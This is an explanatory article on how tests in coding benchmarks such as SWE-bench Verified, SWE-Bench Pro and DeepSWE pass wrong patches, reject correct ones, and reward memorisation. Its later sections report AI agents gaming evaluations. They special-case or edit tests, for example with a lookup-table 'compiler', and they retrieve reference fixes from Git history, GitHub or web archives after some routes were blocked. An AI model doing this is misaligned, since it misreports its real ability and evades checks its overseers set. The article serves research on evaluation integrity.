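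A careful engineer might well add the conversion, but the issue, at least as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. Another engineer could reasonably call such a password the caller's mistake. Scenario coverage can't have an exact value when people disagree about which scenarios a task implies.

How many weak tests researchers find also depends on how hard they look. Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on the patches they had collected for SWE-ABS and exposed wrong patches on only 10 problems, while their own tests exposed them on 251. UTBoost had originally found 26 such problems using older agents' patches. Finding nothing wrong with a benchmark's tests is therefore weak evidence that the tests are good.

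SWE-Bench Pro has harder problems than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests don't appear to be better. Yu and colleagues tried SWE-ABS on 150 Pro problems that at least one agent had passed. Patches failed the new tests on 97 of these problems, and scores on this sample fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than on Verified.

### Recognising the reference patch is a low bar

SWE-bench requires each problem to have at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning one that fails before the reference fix is applied and passes afterward. This shows that the problem's tests can detect one correct fix, but not whether other correct patches will pass or incorrect ones will fail.

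In *SWEPATCHTEST*, a paper from Baidu and two universities, Lu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) measured how large this gap can be. They asked AI agents to write tests for 619 problems from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks. They ran each agent's tests on the old code, the reference patch and an average of 133 other patches per problem, 82,579 in all. They counted the 27,749 patches that had passed their benchmark's official tests as correct and the 54,830 that had failed as incorrect.

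| Agent that wrote the tests | Tests fail on old code and pass on reference patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Problems with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would have met SWE-bench's condition on 59.3% of the problems, but they gave the right result for every patch on only 9.2%. Allowing for uncertainty from the choice of problems, the second figure is between about 7% and 11.5%.

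The final column is a harsh measure because one wrong verdict among more than a hundred patches is enough for a problem to fail. Lu and colleagues had also removed problems whose bugs were consistently easy for test-writing agents to reproduce. The rates for individual patches are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected most of the incorrect patches, but also about half of the correct ones. An agent can always reject more incorrect patches by writing stricter tests, but very strict tests also reject many correct patches.

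These rates are for tests written by AI agents, so we can't use them to judge how often the human-written tests in SWE-bench go wrong. They also depend on treating the official tests as correct, and those tests have faults too. A problem from Caddy, a web server, shows how hard it can be to say which tests are right. The server wouldn't start if its settings listed more than one default network address, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests for the fix.

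Its tests ignored the order of the addresses, so they accepted a patch that fails the official tests, which check the order. Its tests also required an error message when the setting was empty, so they rejected a patch that passes the official tests, which don't require one. The issue doesn't mention the order or the error message. Lu and colleagues count both verdicts as errors, but a programmer working only from the issue couldn't have known what the official tests would require.

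### Correct patches that fail

The main evidence on false rejection comes from OpenAI's two audits. For the February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on every problem and selected the 138 it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

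That percentage applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3, a strong model, often failed them. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Nobody checked the 362 problems outside the audit in the same way. They probably include fewer tests that reject correct patches, since o3 usually passed them, but repeated passes are no evidence that the tests catch wrong patches.

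About 49 of the 82 faulty problems had what OpenAI called narrow tests, which require details of the code that the description doesn't mention. An example comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's structure. A user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, the notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The contributor who fixed this put some of the code in a new function called get_annotation. The tests import that function by name, so any patch that lacks it fails with an import error before the tests check whether the diagrams are right.

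Around 26 more problems had wide tests, which check for behavior the problem description doesn't specify. SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, has a function that solves equations of the form *x*^*n* = *a* (mod *p*), where only the remainder after dividing by *p* matters. If *p* divides *a*, zero is one of the solutions, and a user reported that the function missed it. The contributor's pull request fixed that bug and two others, and its tests cover all three, but the problem description mentions only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

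The remaining seven or so problems had faults that fitted neither group. OpenAI described the 82 as "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer could score at most 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. A fail on one of them doesn't show a lack of skill. Even a pass can be suspicious, because a system that names its function get_annotation may have guessed luckily or seen the reference patch during training.

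OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, published in July, screened all 731 public problems with an automatic filter and closely examined only those it flagged. The filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 problems as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these problems by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged problem, and 249 were judged to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

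The kinds of fault were mostly familiar, though OpenAI renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second name places the fault in the description instead of the tests. That makes sense for the SymPy problem, whose tests would be fair if the description mentioned all three bugs. Other problems had misleading prompts, which point a model towards behaviour that the tests reject.

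The audit also looked for low-coverage tests, which an incomplete fix can pass. The AI-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 problems, in this group, while it was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4%, or about 69. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews. OpenAI thinks the AI-assisted review was conservative, since the engineers were more likely to find several faults in the same problem.

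Even the engineers' 9.4% is probably too low. The 445 problems that the filter didn't flag never got the deeper review, and a filter can easily miss low-coverage tests because a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. SWE-ABS exposed wrong patches on 65% of its Pro sample. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI looked for problems bad enough to call broken, whereas SWE-ABS counts a problem if even one passing patch fails a new test. But a gap this large suggests that reading tests is a poor way to find out which wrong patches would pass.

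Lu and colleagues also checked Pro's tests when they chose problems for SWEPatchTest. A language model scored each problem's tests out of 100 for strictness, relevance and independence from the reference patch, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. Only 461 of Pro's 731 public problems reached the required score of 80, so 37% failed. That is close to OpenAI's estimates, though the percentage depends on the threshold.

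These percentages don't measure the share of verdicts that are wrong, because a flawed test can still give the right verdict. Pylint's tests reject a correct patch only if it lacks the expected function, and seaborn's accept many patches that handle missing data properly. A benchmark with equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections could report the right total but credit a system with solving the wrong problems. Correcting the total requires knowing how often each error occurs.

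The same tests can pass a wrong patch and fail a correct one. A patch for the pylint issue could define a function called get_annotation and pass, even though it gets some type hints wrong in cases the tests don't cover. Another patch could draw every diagram correctly and fail because its author gave the function a different name.

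## How can code pass the tests without doing the task?

Some wrong patches pass because whoever wrote them overlooked a scenario that the tests also leave out. Others pass because of special-casing, which means writing code that gives the right output for the tested scenarios without implementing the general behaviour, as the leap-year table did.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of fault in patches that passed DeepSWE. One task involved a programming language in which a[::-1] = a should reverse the list a. A patch copied items one at a time into the same list it was reading from. On the list 1, 2, 3 this gives 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1, because the first copy overwrites the 3 before the code reads it. The tests only copied from separate lists, where this can't happen.

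The other task involved saving compressed snapshots, and the tests checked only that the compressed data was short enough. A patch passed by cutting bytes off the end, which made the data impossible to decompress. A comment in the code reads "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible".

Both patches are wrong in cases the tests don't cover. The list patch would probably have looked the same with different tests, but cutting the data short is special-casing, because the only reason to do it was to pass that particular check.

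*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of special-casing, such as code that behaves differently when it encounters a file name, sample input or expected text from the tests. It treats special-casing separately from retrieving an existing answer. Both are forms of problem-set manipulation, which is any way of passing that depends on these particular problems and tests and wouldn't work on others of the same kind. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found that on many benchmarks a system could also interfere with the scoring program itself.

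### Where special-casing comes from

Special-casing doesn't require any intention to cheat. It can arise whenever some process keeps the code that passes and discards the rest.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents large programs to write, along with tests they could see and run. One task was to write a compiler for the language C. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up each program in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests, which the agent could not see.

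Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE, the search program that ran the agent repeatedly and picked the most promising version, chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. AIDE could not detect that the table wasn't a compiler.

SWE-bench hides its tests from the system being tested, but the system can often predict that they cover the example in the bug report. Code that handles only that example has a fair chance of passing. The system may also have memorized the project's tests from its training data.

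Training can also make special-casing more common. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did when it passed the tests. A simpler method collects trajectories, the full records of what a system did on each problem, and trains a model to imitate those that ended in a pass. With both methods, the model also learns from wrong patches that pass the tests.

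In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such patches in the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote small programs that ran the training patches and the reference patches on the same inputs. Of 873 patches, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference on a case that the issue describes. The same model then judged 60 of them (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes and most of the others harmless, for example because they only changed the order of some output. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and added 32 more, but no person checked any of these verdicts.

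One of the wrong patches checks for the random-number seeds that the tests use and returns answers from a table. Others have ordinary faults, such as loading only 400 of 589 components, so the 6.9% doesn't measure how often patches special-case the tests.

It's unclear how much a few bad examples affect a model. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Rajan cites an experiment on short functions in which training with weak tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 percentage points.

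### How often does a shortcut exist?

Rajan also measured how many of 100 problems from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2 have tests that a deliberately wrong patch can pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to write such a patch twice for each problem, once with the information a system normally gets and once with the tests as well. Rajan counted a problem only if a patch that passed its tests failed an extra test that the reference patch passes.

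By this standard, 23 of the 100 problems had a shortcut. Another 35 had a passing patch that Rajan's checks couldn't show to be right or wrong. One of the confirmed patches was supposed to rewrite search queries but was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another, for a security setting that should reject dangerous arguments, rejected only the two in the tests. The 23 problems include successes from both kinds of attack, so a system that can't see the tests might not find all of these shortcuts.

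How often shortcuts are found also depends on which model searches for them. On 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found shortcuts for 22.4%, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8% on average over three runs. Both models had seen the tests and the start of the reference patch. When Rajan withheld the reference patch, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%.

Those percentages count any patch that behaves differently from the reference, and some of those patches could be acceptable. If we count only patches that differ on a case the issue describes, Sonnet 5.5's rate with the reference patch is 21.8%. The 49 problems come from only two projects, Astropy and Django.

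Without the reference patch, Sonnet 5.5 often failed to write a wrong patch. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the reference, and it labelled one of them a "minimal true fix". It may have remembered some of these fixes from training. But when a bug is small, fixing it can also be the easiest way to pass the tests, so a system might have little reason to use a shortcut, even if one exists.

### How often do systems take one?

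When code passes ordinary tests, it is hard to tell whether the system took a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the task. No correct solution can pass them, so any code that passes must violate the specification.

Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each problem. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so if a function should return 4 for some input, the test now requires 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so the function must return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes for 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short algorithm problems. For the SWE-bench problems, the researchers checked that the reference patch and the unchanged code both failed the new tests.

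Eight models attempted the problems and could read the tests, edit them and try again after a failure. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The eight models averaged 38% on the conflicting SWE-bench problems.

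Some of these passes came from editing the tests rather than special-casing. On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, more than 79% of the passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder came mainly from test editing. This method wouldn't work on a benchmark that restores the original tests before scoring. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, and on the one-off problems they mostly special-cased. For instance, GPT-4.1 changed Sphinx to recognise a method name from the test and return the text the test expected.

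Code that follows a wrong test is wrong whatever the model's reason, but the model may not be cheating. In a real project, the tests may be right and the description out of date. One task was to make Django stop using some old setting names, but the altered test required it to prefer an old name over the new one. The instructions said whether to follow the description or the test. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and said this would keep Django compatible with existing code. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether that was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

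These percentages also change greatly with the conditions, which is a bigger problem for using them to judge a benchmark score. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems under one set of instructions, but only 1% under the strictest. These instructions made no significant difference to scores on the original problems. When Zhong and colleagues let models report a faulty task and quit, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench problems fell from 54% to 9%. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

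Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but this offers only limited reassurance about SWE-bench. A system has almost no chance of guessing that a hidden test contains a deliberately wrong answer, but it can easily guess that an ordinary one contains the example from the bug report.

Models also take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating on the original problems, with the tests visible. They read some of the flagged transcripts, and most did show cheating, including special-casing. They don't report how often models cheat on ordinary problems, which we would need to know to correct a score.

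More recent models still take shortcuts on impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises results from Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview did so on 37.5% of a different set of impossible coding problems, and its predecessor Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When a prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

### How much do shortcuts add to a score?

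A shortcut raises a score only if the system would otherwise have failed the problem. Suppose 23% of a benchmark's problems have shortcuts, and a system takes the shortcut on a tenth of those but could have solved half of that tenth without it. Its score is too high by 0.23 × 0.10 × 0.50, or about 1.2 percentage points. If it took every shortcut and couldn't have solved any of those problems otherwise, the error would be 23 points. We can therefore infer very little about the error in any particular score from the 23% figure alone.

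There is some evidence that systems take shortcuts on problems they could have solved. Zhong and colleagues found that models were more likely to pass the impossible version of a problem if the original was easy. If this is also true of ordinary problems, many shortcuts add nothing to the score, although the code is still wrong.

SpecBench measures the error more directly, at least for projects with visible tests. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features as a real user would. Zhao and colleagues subtract the pass rate on the held-out tests from the pass rate on the visible tests and call the difference the "reward hacking gap".

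Nearly all the models tested got close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, though even the strongest had one. Larger projects tended to have larger gaps. Among the worst cases, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

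The name "reward hacking gap" is misleading, however, because deliberate exploits were rare. The table lists four of the programs Zhao and colleagues examined.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that is only a table | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% |
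| Claude's C Compiler, written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The database could join two tables and could group rows, but its grouping code couldn't use columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and this kind of failure was more common than a table of stored answers. An agent that works through single-feature tests may never build the parts those features need to share. The tests did shape the code in that sense, but the agent implemented each feature instead of storing the answers.

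Code can have a gap between its visible and held-out scores even if it was written without using the visible tests. If each feature of a program works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a test that combines three features will pass about 86% of the time (0.95³). The developers of Claude's C Compiler never used SpecBench's tests, yet it had a gap of 14.5 points. The gap arose almost entirely because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which 61 of the held-out tests check for, while the visible tests cover ordinary features of the language.

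This also explains how stronger models can have smaller gaps on SpecBench even though Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally took more shortcuts. Weaker models make more mistakes that show up in the held-out tests, which widens their gap even if they special-case nothing. On impossible problems, weaker models tend to take fewer shortcuts, because getting past contradictory tests takes some skill.

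For benchmarks with hidden tests, the closest evidence comes from checking patches that have already passed. Yao and colleagues had an AI agent look for requirements that each patch might violate and write tests for them. They kept a test only if the reference patch passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour it tested.

| Benchmark | Passing patches checked | Share judged wrong | Score before and after |
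|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| All five benchmarks | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

These figures include both special-casing and honest oversights such as the list patch. If the audit caught nearly every wrong patch, the figures are an upper limit on the rate of special-casing, which could be far lower.

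Rajan got a very different result for DeepSWE. Of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, a series of reviews by language models confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two audits differed in their models, patches and standards of proof, but the standards probably explain much of the gap. In Rajan's first check, 542 of the patches (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a stated requirement, close to Yao and colleagues' 43.5%. Two models then both classified 47 of the 542 as wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12 of those, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

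Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound. Yao and colleagues' figure seems less reliable than its precision suggests, because a version of their method that saves work by reusing one patch's tests on others gave quite different results. On three of the benchmarks, this version rejected 1,863 patches, but the full method rejected only about half of those. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to unclear task descriptions. Until people review a sample of the disputed patches, neither figure is a good estimate of how many DeepSWE passes are wrong.

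Rajan's attacks revealed shortcuts on 9 of 112 DeepSWE problems (8.0%). Comparing that figure with the 0.9% doesn't quite show that systems seldom take the shortcuts available to them, because the 8.0% is a share of problems and the 0.9% is a share of patches, and some of the 12 wrong patches may be ordinary mistakes. Still, if the strict reviews are roughly right, special-casing can't have added much to those five models' scores.

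Another approach is to compare scores on problems with and without known shortcuts. Rajan did this for 134 systems on the 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The systems' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 problems where one of Sonnet 5.5's attacks had found a shortcut than on other problems of the same difficulty. This difference isn't clear evidence that the systems benefited from weak tests, because Sonnet 5.5 passed only 32 of the 49 problems by any means, including all 28. Comparing those 32 with the rest gives almost the same difference, 27.1 points.

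So most of the difference reflects how easy the problems are to pass by any means. Rajan combined three rounds of attacks and compared problems that were equally easy to pass. Those with shortcuts still had higher pass rates, by more than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.014). The remaining effect is modest and may not come from special-casing, because weak tests also pass code with honest mistakes.

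## How can a system pass by already having the answer?

Extra tests can expose a special-cased patch, because it fails in some scenarios. But a copy of the reference patch works wherever the human fix works, so extra tests on the same problem can't show whether the system could have written the patch without copying it. Researchers learn more by giving the system different problems, whose answers it can't already have.

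A system can get a published fix before it starts work or while it is working. Contamination means a benchmark's problems or answers were in the model's training data. Answer retrieval means the system finds the fix during the run, on the web or in the project's stored history. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the words differently and includes looking up a solution during a run in "solution contamination".

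An agent has to run commands to retrieve a fix, and its trajectory records them. A model that has memorized the fix can write it without retrieving anything, and its trajectory may look the same as if it had worked out the fix itself. Cutting off internet access prevents most retrieval but doesn't remove fixes the model has memorized.

Sometimes the answer is in the bug report. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that the issue or its comments revealed the solution for 32.67% of successful patches. Following a user's suggestion is normal engineering, but it doesn't show that the system could have found the fix unaided.

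### What models can recite

In February 2026, OpenAI tested for contamination by trying to get models to recite answers. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, it gave GPT-5 the ID, description, reference patch and tests, and 15 turns to extract details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 could change its approach between turns and write the first words of the tested model's reply. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the problem had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could have leaked the answers in its prompts, so a further judge checked the strong cases for leaks, and people reviewed the cases that OpenAI published.

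For some problems, all three models could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a Django problem about usernames that end in a line break. It returned the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. It's hard to see how it could have done this without having seen the fix.

The other two published examples are less convincing. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of Astropy's code word for word, but the reference patch deletes these lines. They were in Astropy before the fix, so the model could have learned them from an old copy of the project. In the other example, the question given to GPT-5 already described the behaviour that the fix removed.

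GPT-5.2 got a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None" and produced two lines of code that OpenAI describes as the exact reference patch. The lines do match, but GPT-5.2 put them in a different place. The reference patch first checks whether the username arrived under another label, such as an email address, and stops only if it finds nothing. GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered the text of the fix, but its version stops before checking, so some valid logins would fail.

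The probe shows that models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems had strong contamination. A model that recites a patch under questioning might still solve the problem independently in a normal run, or a model might use a memory that 15 turns of questions failed to bring out. OpenAI also left out reasoning models and acknowledges that the three models it chose probably differ in capability, so the results can't be used to compare developers.

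In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and check whether its replies contained details it hadn't received. Every model they tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the problems.

That figure includes cases where the model named only the file or function that needed changing, which it could often work out from general knowledge of the project. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2025 study in which models gave the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but up to 53% on files from elsewhere. The better evidence is that each model recalled code from the patch, or details of the tests, on more than 18% of the problems.

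### Why over-strict tests reward memory

Remembering the answer helps most when the tests require a detail that the description leaves out, such as the function name get_annotation in the pylint problem.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning includes the parameter's name and a note that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes.

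Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so a model could match that gain by remembering a few dozen names and parameters. Some of the 31 passes may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped on ordinary problems, so we can't treat 6.2 points as the effect of contamination on GPT-5.2's score. But the comparison explains why OpenAI thought further gains would increasingly reflect what a model had seen in training.

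Removing SWE-bench from the training data wouldn't solve this, because Django's code and release notes contain the same answers. A developer who wants a model to be good at Django has good reason to train on that code and those notes.

Chen and colleagues disguised the projects to try to measure how much this familiarity helps. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, and reordered and rewrote code without changing what it does. In Django, for example, QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Pass rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points for the four models they tested.

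The disguise could simply have made the problems harder, so the researchers repeated the experiment on problems newer than the models. Pass rates on those problems held up, although the agents needed more steps. This suggests that much of the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from losing familiar cues. Still, knowing a project's names and layout isn't the same as knowing the answer, and an engineer who has worked on Django for years has the same advantage.

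### From 100% to 3.66%

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, reported far more extensive recitation in November. They tested four base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. For HumanEval, the benchmark of short functions, they gave each model three solved examples and a problem, then let it keep writing after it answered.

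After answering one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the benchmark's next four problems in order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble". Qin and colleagues counted a problem as leaked only if a model wrote out the full description and reference solution. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing. By this standard, ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 73.8%, and base models from DeepSeek and Tencent leaked less than 10% each.

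The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked problem marked wrong, and ERNIE's fell from 100% to 3.66%. That was the highest adjusted score it could get, because it had recited 158 of the 164 problems and got the other six right (6/164 is 3.66%). A perfect programmer who had memorised the same 158 answers would also get 3.66%, so the low score doesn't show that ERNIE is bad at programming.

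Giving no credit for leaked problems assumes that the model could have solved none of them, while keeping the original score assumes that it could have solved them all. ERNIE's results on MBPP, another benchmark of short Python programs, suggest that the second assumption is much closer to the truth. ERNIE recited only 9.2% of MBPP, and marking those problems wrong lowers its score from 92.6% to 83.6%, so it solved about 92% of the problems it didn't recite. It may have seen some of those too, since a model doesn't necessarily recite everything it remembers. But a model that does this well on MBPP could presumably have solved most of HumanEval without the answers.

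The study also shows why adding tests doesn't reveal memorization. On HumanEval+, which has the same problems with many more tests, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 84.8%. The score of Tencent's model, for which only 6.7% of HumanEval had leaked, also falls, from 88.7% to 77.7%. The extra tests catch faulty code from either model, but they can't show which correct solutions came from memory.

Models can memorise a benchmark's hidden tests as well as its solutions. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, is to harmonise a melody for four voices in the style of Bach. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but when Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions, it included the four ranges that the hidden tests check.

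It could have guessed those from knowledge of choral music. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also stated apparent hidden requirements during ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. These counts are rough because an AI judge made them from a single attempt at each task. Qin and colleagues also cite stronger evidence from Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task to contradict one of its hidden rules and found that the model kept following the old rule.

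### Finding the fix during the run

SWE-bench problems often come with the project's history in Git, which records changes to the code. An agent can find the fix by searching this history unless the benchmark's developers have removed the changes made after the bug report.

During reinforcement learning, a model from the AI company Poolside jumped by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, with no such jump on other benchmarks. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the jump to agents that searched the Git history for the fix. After they removed the later changes from the history, agents looked for the fix on GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and package registries, the sites from which programmers download libraries. The training had rewarded any pass, including one the agent got by retrieving the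 fix.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how common this was in June 2026. Jain works for Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8, run at maximum effort on SWE-Bench Pro, without being shown which runs had passed. It found that the agent had copied the fix from the web in 57% of the runs and searched the Git history for it in 9%. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix.

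Jain then removed the history, blocked the internet except for package registries and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, which is a big drop but much smaller than most people would expect from the 63% figure.

Passes that used retrieval made up about 55 percentage points of the original score (0.63 × 87.1), but sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points. Assuming that all the lost passes depended on retrieval and nothing else changed, Opus 4.8 solved roughly three-quarters of the problems it had first passed using retrieval (about 41 of the 55 points) again without looking up the fix.

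This estimate could be too high, because 14 points is a net change. Opus 4.8 may have solved some problems in the sealed run that it failed in the original, which would hide further losses. In the worst case, it would have solved every problem it had failed before (12.9 points) and every problem it had solved without retrieval (32.2 points). The remaining 27.9 points of its 73.0% score would still have to come from problems where it had retrieved the fix. So if the auditor classified the runs correctly, Opus 4.8 solved at least half of those problems again.

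Dan and colleagues checked this more directly while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. A frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the problems it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those problems (68%).

So the models could probably have produced most of the retrieved answers themselves. This may overstate their ability a little, because models in a sealed environment can still use what they remember, and Jain's agents could still download packages, which sometimes include a newer version of the project with the fix in it.

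Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and names Cursor's own, CursorBench, as an example. But the audit also reflects poorly on Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, whose score on SWE-Bench Pro fell more than any other model's, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The bigger reservation is that the amount of retrieval depends on the instructions, since agents tried it more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping.

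A model that often retrieves answers may still lose few points when it can't. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Jain's sealed environment, but an audit by Datacurve, the startup behind DeepSWE, found that about 25% of its passes on SWE-Bench Pro came from reading the fix in the Git history, according to VentureBeat. The two companies used different setups, and Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model. Both results could still be right if Opus 4.6 mostly looked up fixes that it could have written.

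### Do newer models retrieve more answers?

NIST estimated that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs, for example by reading or installing a later version of the code. Its published examples involve models no newer than GPT-5. Jain's figures for 2026 are hundreds of times higher, but NIST's figure is a lower bound and comes from a different benchmark.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, compared successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI in September. AI judges read the trajectories of passing runs and recorded a violation only when they found evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited a weakness in the evaluation and that this had affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, most violations involved reading the fix in the Git history. Each violation rate is a share of the problems the model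 passed, within a set chosen so that models from the same company could be compared.

| Model | Passed problems compared | With a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
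| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

The samples are small, but the rise and the fall are both too large to be chance. The rise for Anthropic may be understated, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each problem and Fable 5 had one. A violation on any passing attempt counted, so Opus 4.7 had more opportunities to commit one.

It's much less clear why the rates fell. Luo and colleagues used existing runs and didn't make sure every model had the same access to the Git history and the internet. The newest models may be less likely to look for the answer, or the answer may have been harder for them to reach. Dan and colleagues provide a little evidence for the first explanation. They removed the fixes from the Git history but left the network open, and only 25 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs downloaded the repository the problem came from.

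We also can't infer from these rates how common retrieval is on SWE-Bench Pro as a whole. GPT-5.1 Codex passed all 104 of the OpenAI problems, but GPT-5 had solved only 41.8% of the full public set, so the sample must be unusually easy for these models. Luo and colleagues work for Scale AI, which also runs the benchmark. Their judges agreed with two of the authors on all 31 runs where those two gave the same verdict, but the two had disagreed on another eight, which are presumably the difficult cases.

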